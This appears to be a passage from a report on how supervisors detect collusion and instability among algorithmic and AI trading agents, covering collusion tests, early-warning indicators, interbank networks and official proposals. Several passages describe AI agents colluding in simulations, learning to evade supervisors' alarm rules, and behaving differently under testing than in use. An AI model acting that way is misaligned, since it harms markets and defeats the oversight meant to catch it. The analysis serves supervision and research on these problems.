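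In these simulations, the programs are linked through the price, which a transaction network doesn't represent as an edge. If every program trades with the same market maker, the network is a star centred on the market maker, whether the programs collude or compete. There are also no shared funds or messages between the programs that could reveal collusion.

A co-trading network would probably connect colluding programs, since they respond to the same information. But competing programs also respond to it, and those that share a model may do so in much the same way. Suppose 90% of colluding pairs pass a test for similar behaviour, but so do 60% of competing pairs. If 1% of all pairs collude, a pair that passes the test has only a 1.5% chance of colluding.

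Price manipulation leaves slightly more evidence. An analyst who can see the order of trades and each account's holdings may find that a group bought early and sold to trend followers near the peak. But skilled traders who independently expected the price to fall would leave the same pattern.

A better test compares the programs with what competition would produce. Goldstein and his colleagues could calculate the profits of competing traders and of a perfect cartel, because they had designed the market. An analyst can place the observed profit between the two:

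$$\frac{\text{observed profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{cartel profit}-\text{competitive profit}}$$

In the two-program example, an average profit of 9 gives (9 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.75, or three quarters of the way from the competitive profit to the cartel profit. In a real market, the competitive profit is unknown, and an analyst who estimates it too low will mistake skill for collusion.

Imperfect learning makes the comparison harder. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) compared simulated reinforcement learners with a perfectly rational trader who knew how the market worked. The learners behaved broadly like this trader but sometimes fell short. Programs may therefore trade too cautiously because they have learned poorly, even if their caution doesn't raise anyone's profit.

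Controlled tests could separate these explanations. A tester could copy the programs into a simulated market, force one of them to trade aggressively for a round and watch the others. The mechanisms that Goldstein describes suggest different results:

| Explanation | Profits before the test | Response to one aggressive round |
|---|---|---|
| Price-trigger collusion | Above the competitive level | The others trade aggressively for a while, then become cautious again |
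| Collusion from biased learning | Above the competitive level | The others show no deliberate punishment |
| Competition | Near the competitive level | The others show no punishment beyond ordinary adjustment |

The tester could also pair each program with rivals it had not trained against. If profits dropped to the competitive level, the original restraint probably depended on the programs having learned together. The tester would need to repeat these checks for programs that keep learning.

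No one has shown this kind of collusion among reinforcement learners in a real financial market. Goldstein points out that researchers don't have data on which traders use which algorithms. He argues that simulations are still credible because a program doesn't change its behavior just because it is in a laboratory. That avoids a common problem with experiments on people, but it doesn't make the simulated market realistic. Programs in real markets face changing rivals and rules, and they may never trade against the same opponents long enough to learn stable collusion.

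The law may also be poorly suited to such cases. Goldstein notes that regulators have traditionally looked for explicit communication or intent before acting against collusion. A controlled test could reveal how programs that learned a price trigger respond to each other. But there are no agreements or threats to detect among programs that became cautious after bad luck, even though other traders face the same less liquid market.

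## Early warning of market instability

A market can become fragile without any manipulation or collusion. Some researchers look for signs of this fragility before prices fall, using methods from climate science, ecology and medicine. The main idea is critical slowing down, which means that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, beyond which they switch abruptly to a different state.

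### Slower recovery and larger swings

Let x be the distance of some market quantity, such as the gap between buying and selling, from its normal level. In each period, a fraction a of the previous distance remains and new random noise arrives:

$$x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+\text{noise}$$

Let a be the fraction of a disturbance that remains after each period. If a is 0.5, a disturbance of 10 shrinks to 5 after one period and 2.5 after two. If a is 0.9, the disturbance takes almost seven periods to halve. If a reaches 1, disturbances never fade and the system is at its tipping point. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* models disturbances this way and estimates a from the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the one before it.

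Slower recovery also lets disturbances pile up. If the noise has variance s², the variance of x settles at

$$\frac{s^2}{1-a^2}$$

As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.33 to 5.26 times s². The variance rises by almost the same amount, to 5.33 times the original s², if a stays at 0.5 but the shocks double in size. Autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases, because it rises to 0.9 if recovery has slowed but stays at 0.5 if the shocks have grown.

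### From one variable to a group of agents

When many agents influence each other, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of influences replaces *a*. As in the forced-selling models, the market becomes unstable when this eigenvalue reaches 1.

Suppose agents A and B receive independent random shocks with variance s² every period, and half of each agent's disturbance remains after one period. If the agents don't affect each other, each has a variance of 1.33 s² and their correlation is zero. If each also picks up 40% of the other's disturbance, a disturbance that they share shrinks by only 10% a period, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Each agent's variance then rises to 3.14 s² and their correlation to 0.68. An agent with no connection to them would show no change, so an average over the whole market could hide the warning.

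A dynamical network marker is a group like A and B, whose fluctuations and mutual correlations grow before a system changes state. In theory, such a group has three signs:

- Its members fluctuate more.
- The correlations between members become stronger, whether positive or negative.
- The correlations between members and outsiders become weaker, because the members' shared movement drowns out whatever they had in common with the rest.

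A composite indicator combines the three signs:

$$D=\frac{\text{SD}\times \text{PCC}_{\text{in}}}{\text{PCC}_{\text{out}}}$$

SD is the members' average standard deviation, PCC_in is the average strength of the correlations between members, and PCC_out is the average strength of their correlations with outsiders. If SD doubles from 1 to 2, PCC_in rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and PCC_out drops from 0.2 to 0.1, D rises from 1 to 16.

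The method comes from disease research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2012) developed it in *Detecting early-warning signals for sudden deterioration of complex diseases* to find a tipping point from only a few samples. One of them, Kazuyuki Aihara, later worked with Ito on the Tokyo study.

### The Tokyo forecasts

Ito and colleagues looked for a marker group among the 186 participants they had assembled from Tokyo server codes. The period they studied includes the market turmoil at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They described each participant's activity, minute by minute, with three families of time series:

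- the volume of its orders or trades
- its centrality in the co-trading network
- how unevenly its orders or trades were spaced within each minute.

Each family has nine versions, such as new buy orders or completed sales. Nine more co-trading series take volume into account, making 36 types in all.

The correlations between participants were too noisy to use, so Ito and colleagues tested only one part of the network marker, whether fluctuations grew. Only the co-trading series contain information about how participants relate to each other.

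For each participant, they calculated the standard deviation of minute-to-minute changes in activity, averaged it over five trading days and compared the result with the average five days earlier:

$$R_i(d)=\log\frac{\overline{\text{SD}}_i(d)}{\overline{\text{SD}}_i(d-5)}$$

A positive R means participant i's activity has become more erratic than a week earlier. R was compared with day-to-day jumps in the volatility of Topix, a broad index of Tokyo shares.

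The first analysis classed the top 20% of days on each measure as high and tested whether a high R tended to come before a high jump in volatility. For some participants it did, by one to five days. The lead varied by participant and type of series, and many results fluctuated too much to show a clear pattern.

The second analysis covered the five days with the largest jumps in volatility, leaving out consecutive days: 8 January, 25 February, 9 March, 13 March and 28 August 2020. For each day, Ito and colleagues used the other four to choose a marker group of up to ten participants whose R had been high in the days up to and including the turmoil. They then checked whether the group's average R also rose before the remaining day.

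The indicator rose most clearly before 8 January and 28 August. In February it rose sharply, but from a low level to only a modest peak. In March it swung so widely that no clear rise preceded either of the two days, perhaps because they were close together and the indicator reacts slowly. The method was therefore least informative in the middle of the year's worst crisis.

The same participants often appeared in several marker groups. Ito and colleagues see this as a sign that the groups are robust, but some overlap is likely because any two groups share three of their four training days. A participant with one extreme week could easily qualify for both.

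The participants that appeared most often didn't place an unusual number of orders. One of them, a broker, was at the centre of the co-trading network in every month from November 2019 to September 2020. The study uses "broker" for desks that trade on their own account but don't meet its test for high-frequency trading. It would make sense for a supervisor to examine this broker, but its central position doesn't show that it caused or spread the turmoil, and the kind of program it used is unknown.

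### How strong the Tokyo evidence is

The indicator rose before only three of the five events, even if we count February as a success, and five events is a very small sample. If the indicator also rose before a third of ordinary days, it would rise before three or more of five events by chance 21% of the time.

The number of comparisons makes chance findings more likely. The 186 participants and 36 types of series give 6,696 combinations. If each test had a 5% false positive rate, about 335 combinations would pass by chance at each lead time, and the first analysis tested five lead times. The true number is lower because some series had too little data to test, but Ito and colleagues describe no correction for multiple comparisons.

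Testing on a fifth day is forecasting only if all four training days came earlier. To predict 8 January, the method chose its group using events in February, March and August, which a supervisor in January could not have done. Only 28 August came after all four of its training days.

The cause of the turmoil on 28 August was outside the market. Bloomberg's *Yen Jumps, Japan Stocks Sink After Reports Say Abe Plans to Quit* (2020) reported that Topix lost its gains and fell by as much as 1.6% after the broadcaster NHK said Japan's prime minister planned to resign because of his health. According to Naharnet's *Nikkei Closes Down 1.4% on Reports Japan PM to Resign*, the news came hours before his scheduled news conference. Some traders may have been preparing for an announcement, which could explain unusual activity beforehand, but such activity would not be a sign that the market was approaching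 a tipping point.

A scheduled event may also explain the other clear success, on 8 January. That was two days before a Special Quotation day, when the exchange sets the final settlement prices of futures and options. Ito and colleagues say the indicator probably picked up traders adjusting their positions in advance. They count this in the method's favour because it found the change without being given the date. But supervisors already know these dates, so a fair test would check whether the indicator provides information beyond a list of scheduled events.

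The printed smoothing formula averages each day with the four days after it. If the researchers followed it, the value for Monday 24 August includes data from Friday 28 August, and the apparent lead of up to four days could come from the turmoil itself. The formula may be a misprint, since the text mentions only a moving average over five consecutive days.

The other problem is that the indicator measures changes in activity rather than its level. In the one-variable equation, the variance of the change from one period to the next is 2s²/(1 + a), which falls from 1.33s² to 1.05s² as a rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the logarithm of a participant's activity followed that equation, critical slowing down would make the indicator fall, and larger shocks would be a better explanation for a rise.

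Ito and colleagues set no alert threshold and report no false-alarm rate, though they acknowledge that a practical system would need a threshold and a known lead time. A useful next step would be to repeat the whole procedure with many random sets of five ordinary days. If the chosen groups became more erratic before those days about as often, the signal would have no value as a warning.

### Crashes without slowing down

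Other studies cast doubt on whether market crashes follow the theory at all. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined three US and two European share indices. Before major crashes, variance rose strongly but autocorrelation showed little or no trend. They suggest that growing shocks caused the crashes while the markets were still far from the tipping point, as in the example where the noise doubles and *a* stays at 0.5.

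Rising variance could still be a warning, but an imprecise one. Guttal and colleagues searched 115 years of the Dow Jones index for strong upward trends in variance and found 16 signals. Nine came before recognised crises, with lead times of about three months to five years, and seven were false alarms. The signal for the dot-com crash of March 2000 first appeared at the end of 1995, so a fund that sold its shares then would have missed more than four years of a rising market.

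The preprint *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) tests the theory on seven waves of forced selling in Bitcoin perpetual futures between 2022 and 2025. These contracts have no expiry date and let traders bet on Bitcoin's price with borrowed money. When a trader's losses pass a limit, the exchange's program, a fixed-rule agent, closes the position.

Garcia Seuma analyzed seven market events and found no measure that gave a consistent autocorrelation warning. Before the October 2025 crash, autocorrelation rose in measures of leverage and order flow but not in the price. The pattern reversed before a crash in August 2024, when the price showed the signal under 28 of 39 combinations of settings and the total value of open contracts showed it under only three. The price signal appeared before five of the seven events but was largely absent before the other two, which followed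 sudden news about tariffs.

The ratio of aggressive buying to aggressive selling became less variable before all six events with suitable data, whereas critical slowing down predicts that variance will rise. Garcia Seuma compared the events with 300 ordinary moments, and four of the six fell among the most extreme 5%. This comparison makes the pattern more credible than an unusual chart before a single crash, but Garcia Seuma considers the pattern too weak to warn of individual events.

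*The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) tested a score that combines the autocorrelation and variance of small investors' order flow. The score was little better than guessing (AUC 0.504 to 0.560) at predicting when the price impact of institutional trading would change from positive to negative. Such early warning signals can also be false positives. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always show them without having a critical transition.

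### How a null model can create or hide a warning

A warning depends on what the analyst treats as normal. In *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli (2013) studied debts between Dutch banks at the end of each quarter from 1998 to 2008. Each of the 44 networks has between 91 and 102 banks, and an edge means that one bank owed another more than 1.5 million euros. Networks of trading agents pose the same statistical problem.

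The numbers of banks and edges gave no sign of the 2008 crisis. Reciprocity, the share of edges that run both ways, stayed near 0.26 for most of the period and then fell by about 40% in 2008. To find out whether there had been an earlier change, Squartini and colleagues compared each network with null models, which are random networks that keep some features of the real one. They measured the difference as

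$$z=\frac{X-\langle X\rangle}{\sigma}$$

Here X is the observed count, such as the number of reciprocated pairs, and ⟨X⟩ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that count across the random networks.

The simplest null model keeps only the numbers of banks and edges, so every possible edge is equally likely. A stricter model also preserves how many lenders and borrowers each bank has. The difference matters in a hypothetical system with 10 large banks and 90 small ones, where the chance of an edge in a given direction is 80% between two large banks, 30% between a large bank and a small one, and 4% between two small banks. Overall, about 9% of possible edges exist.

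Under the simple model, about 9% of edges would be reciprocated. Under the stricter model, the figure would be about 25%, because large banks have so many edges that they often owe each other money by chance. An observed figure of 20% would therefore be unusually high by the simple model and unusually low by the stricter one.

In the Dutch data, the simple model showed an abrupt change in 2008, too late to be a warning. Under the stricter model, reciprocity was slightly higher than expected until the end of 2004. It dropped below the expected level in early 2005 and moved further from it until the crisis, a drift that would have given about three years' notice. The simple model did not show this drift because it did not account for the differences between banks.

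An even earlier pattern involved loops in which X owes Y, Y owes Z and Z owes X, with no debts in the opposite direction. These loops were unusually common from late 2000 to the end of 2004. Squartini and colleagues think they may have led banks to underestimate their risks, because a bank may not know that its own risk comes back to it through two other banks. From 2005, the loops became unusually rare, so a supervisor would have had to treat first a surplus and then a shortage of them as a warning of the same crisis.

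The stricter model is the better benchmark because real banks differ greatly in size. But the study covers one country and one crisis, and the researchers divided the data into periods already knowing when the crisis had happened. They examined 13 patterns of three banks as well as the pairs, which gave them many chances to find a trend. A supervisor in 2005 would have seen only the start of the drift and could not have known whether it would continue.

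The warning also requires data on the actual debts between banks. If supervisors knew only how many lenders and borrowers each bank had and estimated the most likely network from those counts, the estimate would match the stricter null model by construction, so the drift would disappear.

### What a usable alarm needs

A supervisor needs to fix the warning threshold in advance, because almost any fluctuating indicator has a peak somewhere before a crash. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more events. In the ecology study *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, more than half of the signals were false positives at a threshold of one standard deviation. At two standard deviations, the false-positive rate fell to about 10%, while the method still detected up to 65% of collapses.

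The alarm also needs a known lead time. A warning of instability within five days could justify checking that market makers have enough capital, whereas one of instability within five years gives little reason to act today.

Because crashes are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, the same base-rate problem that affects the detection of manipulation. An alarm based on the most extreme 5% of Garcia Seuma's order-flow readings would have caught four of six crashes. But if 5% of ordinary days also set it off, a supervisor who checked once a day would get about 18 false alarms a year, or more than 50 over the three years that those crashes span.

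The last requirement is a test on later data, with the marker group, formula and threshold all fixed beforehand. Kohli's fragility index passed a test on economies that played no part in fitting it, but all of them were simulated. None of the studies of real markets and banks below meets all four requirements:

| Study | Threshold | Lead time | False alarms | Test on later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
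| Ito and colleagues | None | One to five days | Not reported | One day of turmoil |
| Squartini and colleagues | None | About three years | Not reported | None |
| Guttal and colleagues | Trend score above 0.9 | Three months to five years | 7 of 16 signals | None |
| Garcia Seuma, order-flow pattern | None for an alarm | Not established | 5% of ordinary moments at the level used for comparison | None |

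Such a test takes time, because a market with four days of severe turmoil a year would provide only 20 events in five years. If the alarm detected 13 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%. Firms may also replace or retrain many of their trading agents in those five years, so the estimate could be out of date by the time it is reliable.

### Daily signals and agents that act in milliseconds

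The Tokyo indicator compares one week of trading with the week before, so it can't follow a crisis that develops within minutes. In the Flash Crash, the order book was nearly empty 13 minutes after the large automated sale began.

Recording activity once a minute can also hide slowing down among fast agents. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* explains that measurements must be frequent enough to capture a system's own fast movements. For example, programs that respond to each other every 5 milliseconds, with an a of 0.999 per response, are very close to the tipping point, yet a disturbance halves in about 3.5 seconds and practically disappears within a minute. The autocorrelation is 0.999 in the 5-millisecond data but almost zero in the one-minute data. The variance would still be high, but from that alone an analyst couldn't tell whether recovery had slowed or the shocks had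 grown.

Garcia Seuma suggests that the price showed no warning signs before the two tariff shocks because there was no gradual approach to instability to detect. In both cases, the market reacted within minutes of an unexpected announcement. Faster data will not help when instability arises this way.

A daily signal is better suited to vulnerabilities that build up slowly, such as rising leverage or growing dependence on a few market makers. If the signal were reliable, a supervisor could use it to question firms or ask for more collateral, but not to decide when to halt trading. Conditions in the order book automatically triggered the exchange's five-second pause in the Flash Crash, so no forecast was needed.

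Ito and colleagues propose analysing intervals of several minutes and studying high-frequency traders separately. Shorter intervals would exclude news that arrives overnight from foreign markets. But more frequent checks can produce more false alarms. The Tokyo data cover five hours of trading a day, so a test every minute with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day.

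## How supervisors use network analysis and what they cannot see

Central banks and market supervisors use network analysis mainly to find weaknesses that build up over months, such as rising debt or dependence on a few dealers. The nodes in their networks are banks, funds and clearing houses. Some of these institutions run trading agents, but the networks don't show which ones do or how the agents behave.

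### Three networks of institutions

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company defaults. Since 2014, EU law has required both parties to a derivative contract to report it to a data repository. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, published an early map based on these reports in *Shedding light on dark markets* (2016). Abad and colleagues cleaned the data and built a network whose edges were the contracts between institutions. A few large dealers were at the centre, and most other participants had contracts with only a few counterparties.

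Such a map can reveal that several dealers depend on the same institution. Suppose a dealer has promised to pay 100 if a company defaults, and has bought promises of 98 from others. If the company defaults and everyone pays, the dealer loses only 2. If the seller of half its protection can't pay, the dealer loses 51. The dealer knows who sold it protection, but only a market-wide map would show that five other dealers rely on the same seller.

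Mexico's central bank has unusually complete data on what the country's banks owe each other. Poledna and colleagues (2015), in *The multi-layer network nature of systemic risk and its implications for the costs of financial crises*, used daily figures from 2007 to 2013. They built one layer for each of four kinds of exposure: loans and deposits, derivatives, securities, and foreign exchange. They then calculated each bank's DebtRank, the share of the system's value that its failure would destroy, and combined the scores into an expected loss:

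$$\text{expected loss}=V\sum_i p_i R_i$$

V is the total value at stake, $p_i$ is bank i's chance of default and $R_i$ is its DebtRank. If V is 1,000, a bank with a 1% chance of default and a DebtRank of 0.2 adds 2 to the expected loss. By the end of the period, expected losses were up to four times as high as before the 2007–08 financial crisis.

The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario added people's reactions to the network map. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the Bank gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses the same hypothetical market shock and asked what they would do. It worked out how their combined actions would move markets, then asked again with those effects included. Together, the firms' responses made the shock worse.

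Hedge funds and the liability-driven investment (LDI) funds that pension schemes use often buy UK government bonds, or gilts, with money borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repos. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that the Bank had asked these funds what they would do if dealers lent them less. Many replied that they would have to close repo-financed positions. Asking funds directly is therefore one way for supervisors to learn about selling limits like those in the five-agent market.

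The Bank launched a second exercise in December 2025, covering private equity and private credit. It involves 46 institutions, and the Bank expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027. Between these exercises, staff combine reports on derivatives, repos and funds. They also ask fund managers how large a loss would make them reduce their debt, and use the answers in simulations.

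A hedge fund that runs 50 algorithms is still a single node in this work. If one algorithm buys 100 gilts while another sells 100, the fund's holdings don't change. A fault that stopped only the buyer would surprise anyone watching the fund's total.

### What runs and what officials propose

Official concern about AI trading grew over the year to the end of 2026. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of a "wait-and-see approach" (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). The Bank rejected the description.

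The Bank's main experiment on AI trading is Project Logos, which it runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. BIS's project summary, *Project Logos* (2026), describes a simulated market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others use language models. The researchers want to know how the language-model agents interpret information, divide their money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The summary also lists experiments with interventions and two planned outputs, a proof of concept and a report.

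Logos should help explain how language-model agents manage portfolios. It is less likely to help with high-frequency trading, and its results will depend on how closely the simulated market resembles a real one.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed possible remedies under study in her June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She asked whether designers could write public policy goals into trading agents' objectives, and whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also suggested that central banks could build a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation for testing how participants affect one another.

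In November, Hall warned that autonomous AI agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Reinforcement learners have done all three in simulations, but nobody has shown that language-model agents do so in real markets.

Later that month, the committee stated in the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual AI agents and the dynamics between them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considered the use of such agents in systemically important functions limited.

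The best UK figures come from a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. According to Business Quarter, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers every use of AI, from customer service to coding, so it doesn't show how many of these agents trade. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the firms that took part rather than the whole sector.

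In the EU, the most relevant step was the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026 by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the markets regulator. ESMA wrote it to make national supervisors treat algorithmic trading more consistently. The briefing covers testing, governance, outsourcing and pre-trade controls, which block faulty orders before they reach the market, and it draws on a joint review of those controls in 2024. It is not binding, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* points out, but the EU law it interprets is.

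According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a program sets any one feature of an order, even if a person is involved. If a fund manager chooses the share and the quantity and a language model chooses the price, that is algorithmic trading. Firms therefore can't avoid the rules just by having a person make some of the decisions. But the briefing's tests and controls apply to each firm separately, and every seller in the five-agent market would probably have passed them.

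Supervisors also use AI themselves. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that agencies use it to monitor exposures and communication, but this is not evidence that the tools detect more trouble than older methods.

| Work | Position at the end of 2026 | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England's combined derivatives, repo and fund data | In use | Institutions |
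| Second system-wide exploratory scenario | Under way, report due in 2027 | Institutions in private markets |
| ESMA briefing | Published, not binding | Firms' algorithms and controls |
| AI tools at supervisory agencies | In use | Exposures and communication |
| Project Logos | Under way | Simulated agents |
| Digital twin of the financial system | Suggested | Interactions between participants |
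| Policy goals in agents' objectives | Under study | Not a monitoring tool |
| Market-wide AI kill switch | Under study | Not a monitoring tool |

### Missing links

Supervisors often know how much each institution has lent and borrowed in total but not who lent to whom. A common method, called maximum entropy, spreads the loans as evenly as the totals allow. If the lenders and borrowers are separate groups, the estimated loan from lender i to borrower j is

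$$x_{ij}=\frac{L_i B_j}{T}$$

where $L_i$ is the total that i has lent, $B_j$ is the total that j has borrowed and T is the sum of all loans.

Suppose four banks have each lent 10 and four companies have each borrowed 10. In reality, each bank has lent everything to a different company. Maximum entropy estimates that each bank has lent 10 × 10/40 = 2.5 to each company. If each bank has equity of 4 and one company repays nothing, the bank that lent to it loses 10 and fails. In the estimated network, all four banks lose 2.5 and survive, so a supervisor relying on the estimate would miss the risk.

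The estimate can also overstate contagion. If each bank has equity of only 2, it predicts that all four will fail, when only one does. *Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market* (Mistrulli, 2011) compared maximum entropy estimates of loans between Italian banks with the actual loans, and found that the estimates tended to understate contagion but overstated it in some conditions. A supervisor therefore can't correct the result by adding a safety margin. It would be better to generate many networks that fit the known totals and see how much the losses vary.

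Even detailed transaction reports omit some links. The Bank of England has only a limited view of who ultimately owns gilts, incomplete coverage of funds based outside the UK, and partial information on the risks that hedge funds take. Its figures on equity derivatives may miss hedge funds if neither the fund nor its manager is in the UK. These funds may be the ones that connect the UK to a crisis elsewhere.

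### Missing layers

A supervisor with data on every link in one market can still underestimate systemic risk. Poledna and colleagues found that looking at only one of the four Mexican layers underestimated total systemic risk by up to 90%. Even adding up the risks of the separate layers gave too low a figure.

The reason is that losses can pass from one layer to another. Suppose bank Y has lent bank X an amount equal to half of Y's equity, and bank Z has a derivative exposure to Y worth half of Z's equity. If X fails, Y loses 50% of its equity. Under the DebtRank rule, Z then loses 25% of its equity.

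| Layers included | Loss at Y | Loss at Z | Total, in banks' worth of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans only | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Derivatives only | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Both | 50% | 25% | 0.75 |

The losses calculated separately for the two layers add up to 0.50, but the actual loss is 0.75 because the path from X to Z exists only in the combined network.

The Mexican study covered banks and four kinds of contract. A similar study of trading agents would need information on their trades, holdings, debts, models, data feeds and cloud providers. The Bank of England can combine information on some of the financial layers for institutions. For example, a hedge fund can increase its exposure to shares by borrowing or by using a derivative, and the Bank now looks at both. It found that UK banks were providing more of both the loans and the derivatives.

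Technology is the hardest layer to add. The committee warned in its November report that common technologies and providers were connecting financial firms more closely. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank also cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to depend on one provider of critical software. An agent that loses its cloud service may stop trading without having lost any money, which a model of financial contagion alone would not predict.

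### Agents outside firms and across borders

Much of the official work starts with regulated firms, so it can miss agents that private customers run through ordinary accounts. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside programs' access to customer accounts. This may reduce the number of unsafe agents, but it could also lead some owners to disguise their agents as people.

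The committee says a financial institution needs to know which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. These facts would help settle disputes and assign blame. They would also give a supervisor the labels needed to draw a network of agents, if brokers collected them in the same form.

Suppose an agent buys 1,000 shares on one exchange and sells 1,000 on another. The first exchange sees a large buyer and the second sees a large seller, though the agent's total holding hasn't changed. Neither exchange can tell from its own records whether the agent is a harmless arbitrageur or is building up a dangerous position. If the exchanges are in different countries, their supervisors may need a legal agreement before they can compare records.

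Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing AI models before and after their release. Testing the same model in several countries would help with shared faults, but it wouldn't show which agents use the model or what they own.

### How monitored agents adapt

A measure can lose its value once people know that supervisors act on it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when authorities use them for control. If a supervisor questions any trader with more than 20% of a market's volume, a firm with 30% can split its trading between two companies with 15% each. Both companies fall below the threshold, but the market depends on the firm as much as before.

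A reinforcement learner can learn to evade an alarm rule without anyone intending it to. Suppose its usual strategy earns 100 but has a 20% chance of triggering an alarm that costs its owner 200. If the owner includes this cost in the reward, the strategy is worth 100 − 40 = 60 on average. A variation that earns 90 and triggers the alarm 1% of the time is worth 88, so training will favour the variation. If both strategies do the same harm to the market, the supervisor receives fewer alarms even though the harm has not fallen.

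Owners can produce the same result even if their agents never learn. A firm may run 20 fixed-rule programs and shut down those that the supervisor questions. The remaining programs are those that the supervisor's measure doesn't detect, whether or not they are safer.

Well before his November remarks, Hall (2024) examined in *Monsters in the deep?* how firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong. Being held responsible gives a person a reason to look beyond the official measure, but only if investigators can later work out what the agent did.

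The test for closed positions on Polymarket is easy to evade. A measure of debt is harder to game, because to show less debt an agent's owner must either borrow less, which reduces the danger, or hide a loan that the lender may also have to report. Supervisors should therefore rely most on measures that an agent can improve only by becoming less dangerous.

Warnings are also harder to evaluate when supervisors act on them. If a supervisor responds to an alarm by persuading several funds to reduce their debt, and no crash follows, the alarm may have been false or the action may have worked. The more often supervisors act, the less they can learn from their records about what would have happened otherwise.

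### Replies and their costs

Supervisors can make evasion harder by using several tests and keeping the exact thresholds secret. An agent that learns to avoid one test may then fail another. But more tests produce more false alarms. If ten independent tests each have a 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent agent has a 9.6% chance of failing at least one. Requiring two failures reduces this to about 0.4%, but misses agents that only one test correctly flags. These figures are approximate because tests that use the same trading data are rarely independent. Secret thresholds also make it difficult for honest firms to know how to comply or to challenge a decision.

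Supervisors could also test agents directly by repeating the Bank's exploratory scenario with software. A supervisor could give each fund's agents price data showing a 5% fall and record their orders, instead of asking the fund what it would do. It could then calculate new prices from all the orders and run another round. This would provide evidence about how agents respond to each other, which a firm can't get by testing only its own programs.

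Firms would have to share valuable strategies or allow the supervisor to run them in a protected setting. They would also have to repeat the tests after every important update. If 200 agents each changed once a month, there would be 2,400 updates a year, and a change in one agent could affect how the others behave. Breeden notes that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real life. Random checks on agents already in use would make this easier to detect.

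Supervisors could also require firms to report the model and version behind each agent. In the EU, a firm could submit a list matching each algorithm code in its transaction reports to a model, version, main data sources and risk rules, with the dates of any changes. It would then report only the changes instead of repeating the same details in millions of trade reports. If 300 algorithms at 80 firms changed their behaviour on the day a developer released a new version, the supervisor could quickly connect the change to the release.

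The list would have gaps because an agent may choose between several models for each task, a provider may change a model without changing its name, and private customers may not know which version they use. A complete list would also be valuable to thieves, since it would show which fault could affect the most money. Limiting access and publishing only totals would reduce this risk. The cryptographic methods that Kohli tested could also allow some calculations without a central list of clients' trades.

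New reports also cost money. The Bank's July report sets out three principles for UK reporting reform: collect data only where proportionate, let firms report the data once, and share it between UK authorities. Under these principles, supervisors could reasonably start with large firms and with agents that can trade without approval, but they could then miss thousands of small agents using one model.

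According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. These reports could give researchers labelled cases of agents that went wrong, which they badly need. But the reports will give a poor estimate of how often failures occur, because firms can't report what they don't notice and may disagree about what counts as a near-miss.

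### From a finding to an action

EU and UK firms generally have until the end of the next working day to report a trade, so supervisors cannot use transaction reports to stop a crash like the one in May 2010, which would be over long before then. They can use the reports to set rules before a crisis or investigate afterwards, but only exchanges, brokers and the firms themselves can act within seconds.

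| Finding | Possible action | Who can act in time | Risk to liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trader has a very large or indebted position | Position limit | Supervisor or exchange in advance | High if the limit applies to a market maker |
| Many traders have similar positions or suppliers | Disclosure of the total | Supervisor over weeks or months | A warning could start a rush to sell |
| Many agents sell on the same signal | Staggered execution | Firm or platform in advance | Low, but sellers carry losses for longer |
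| The order book is emptying | Trading halt | Exchange, automatically | Stops all trading on that venue |
| A particular agent is malfunctioning | Individual kill switch | Firm, broker or exchange | Depends on the agent's role |
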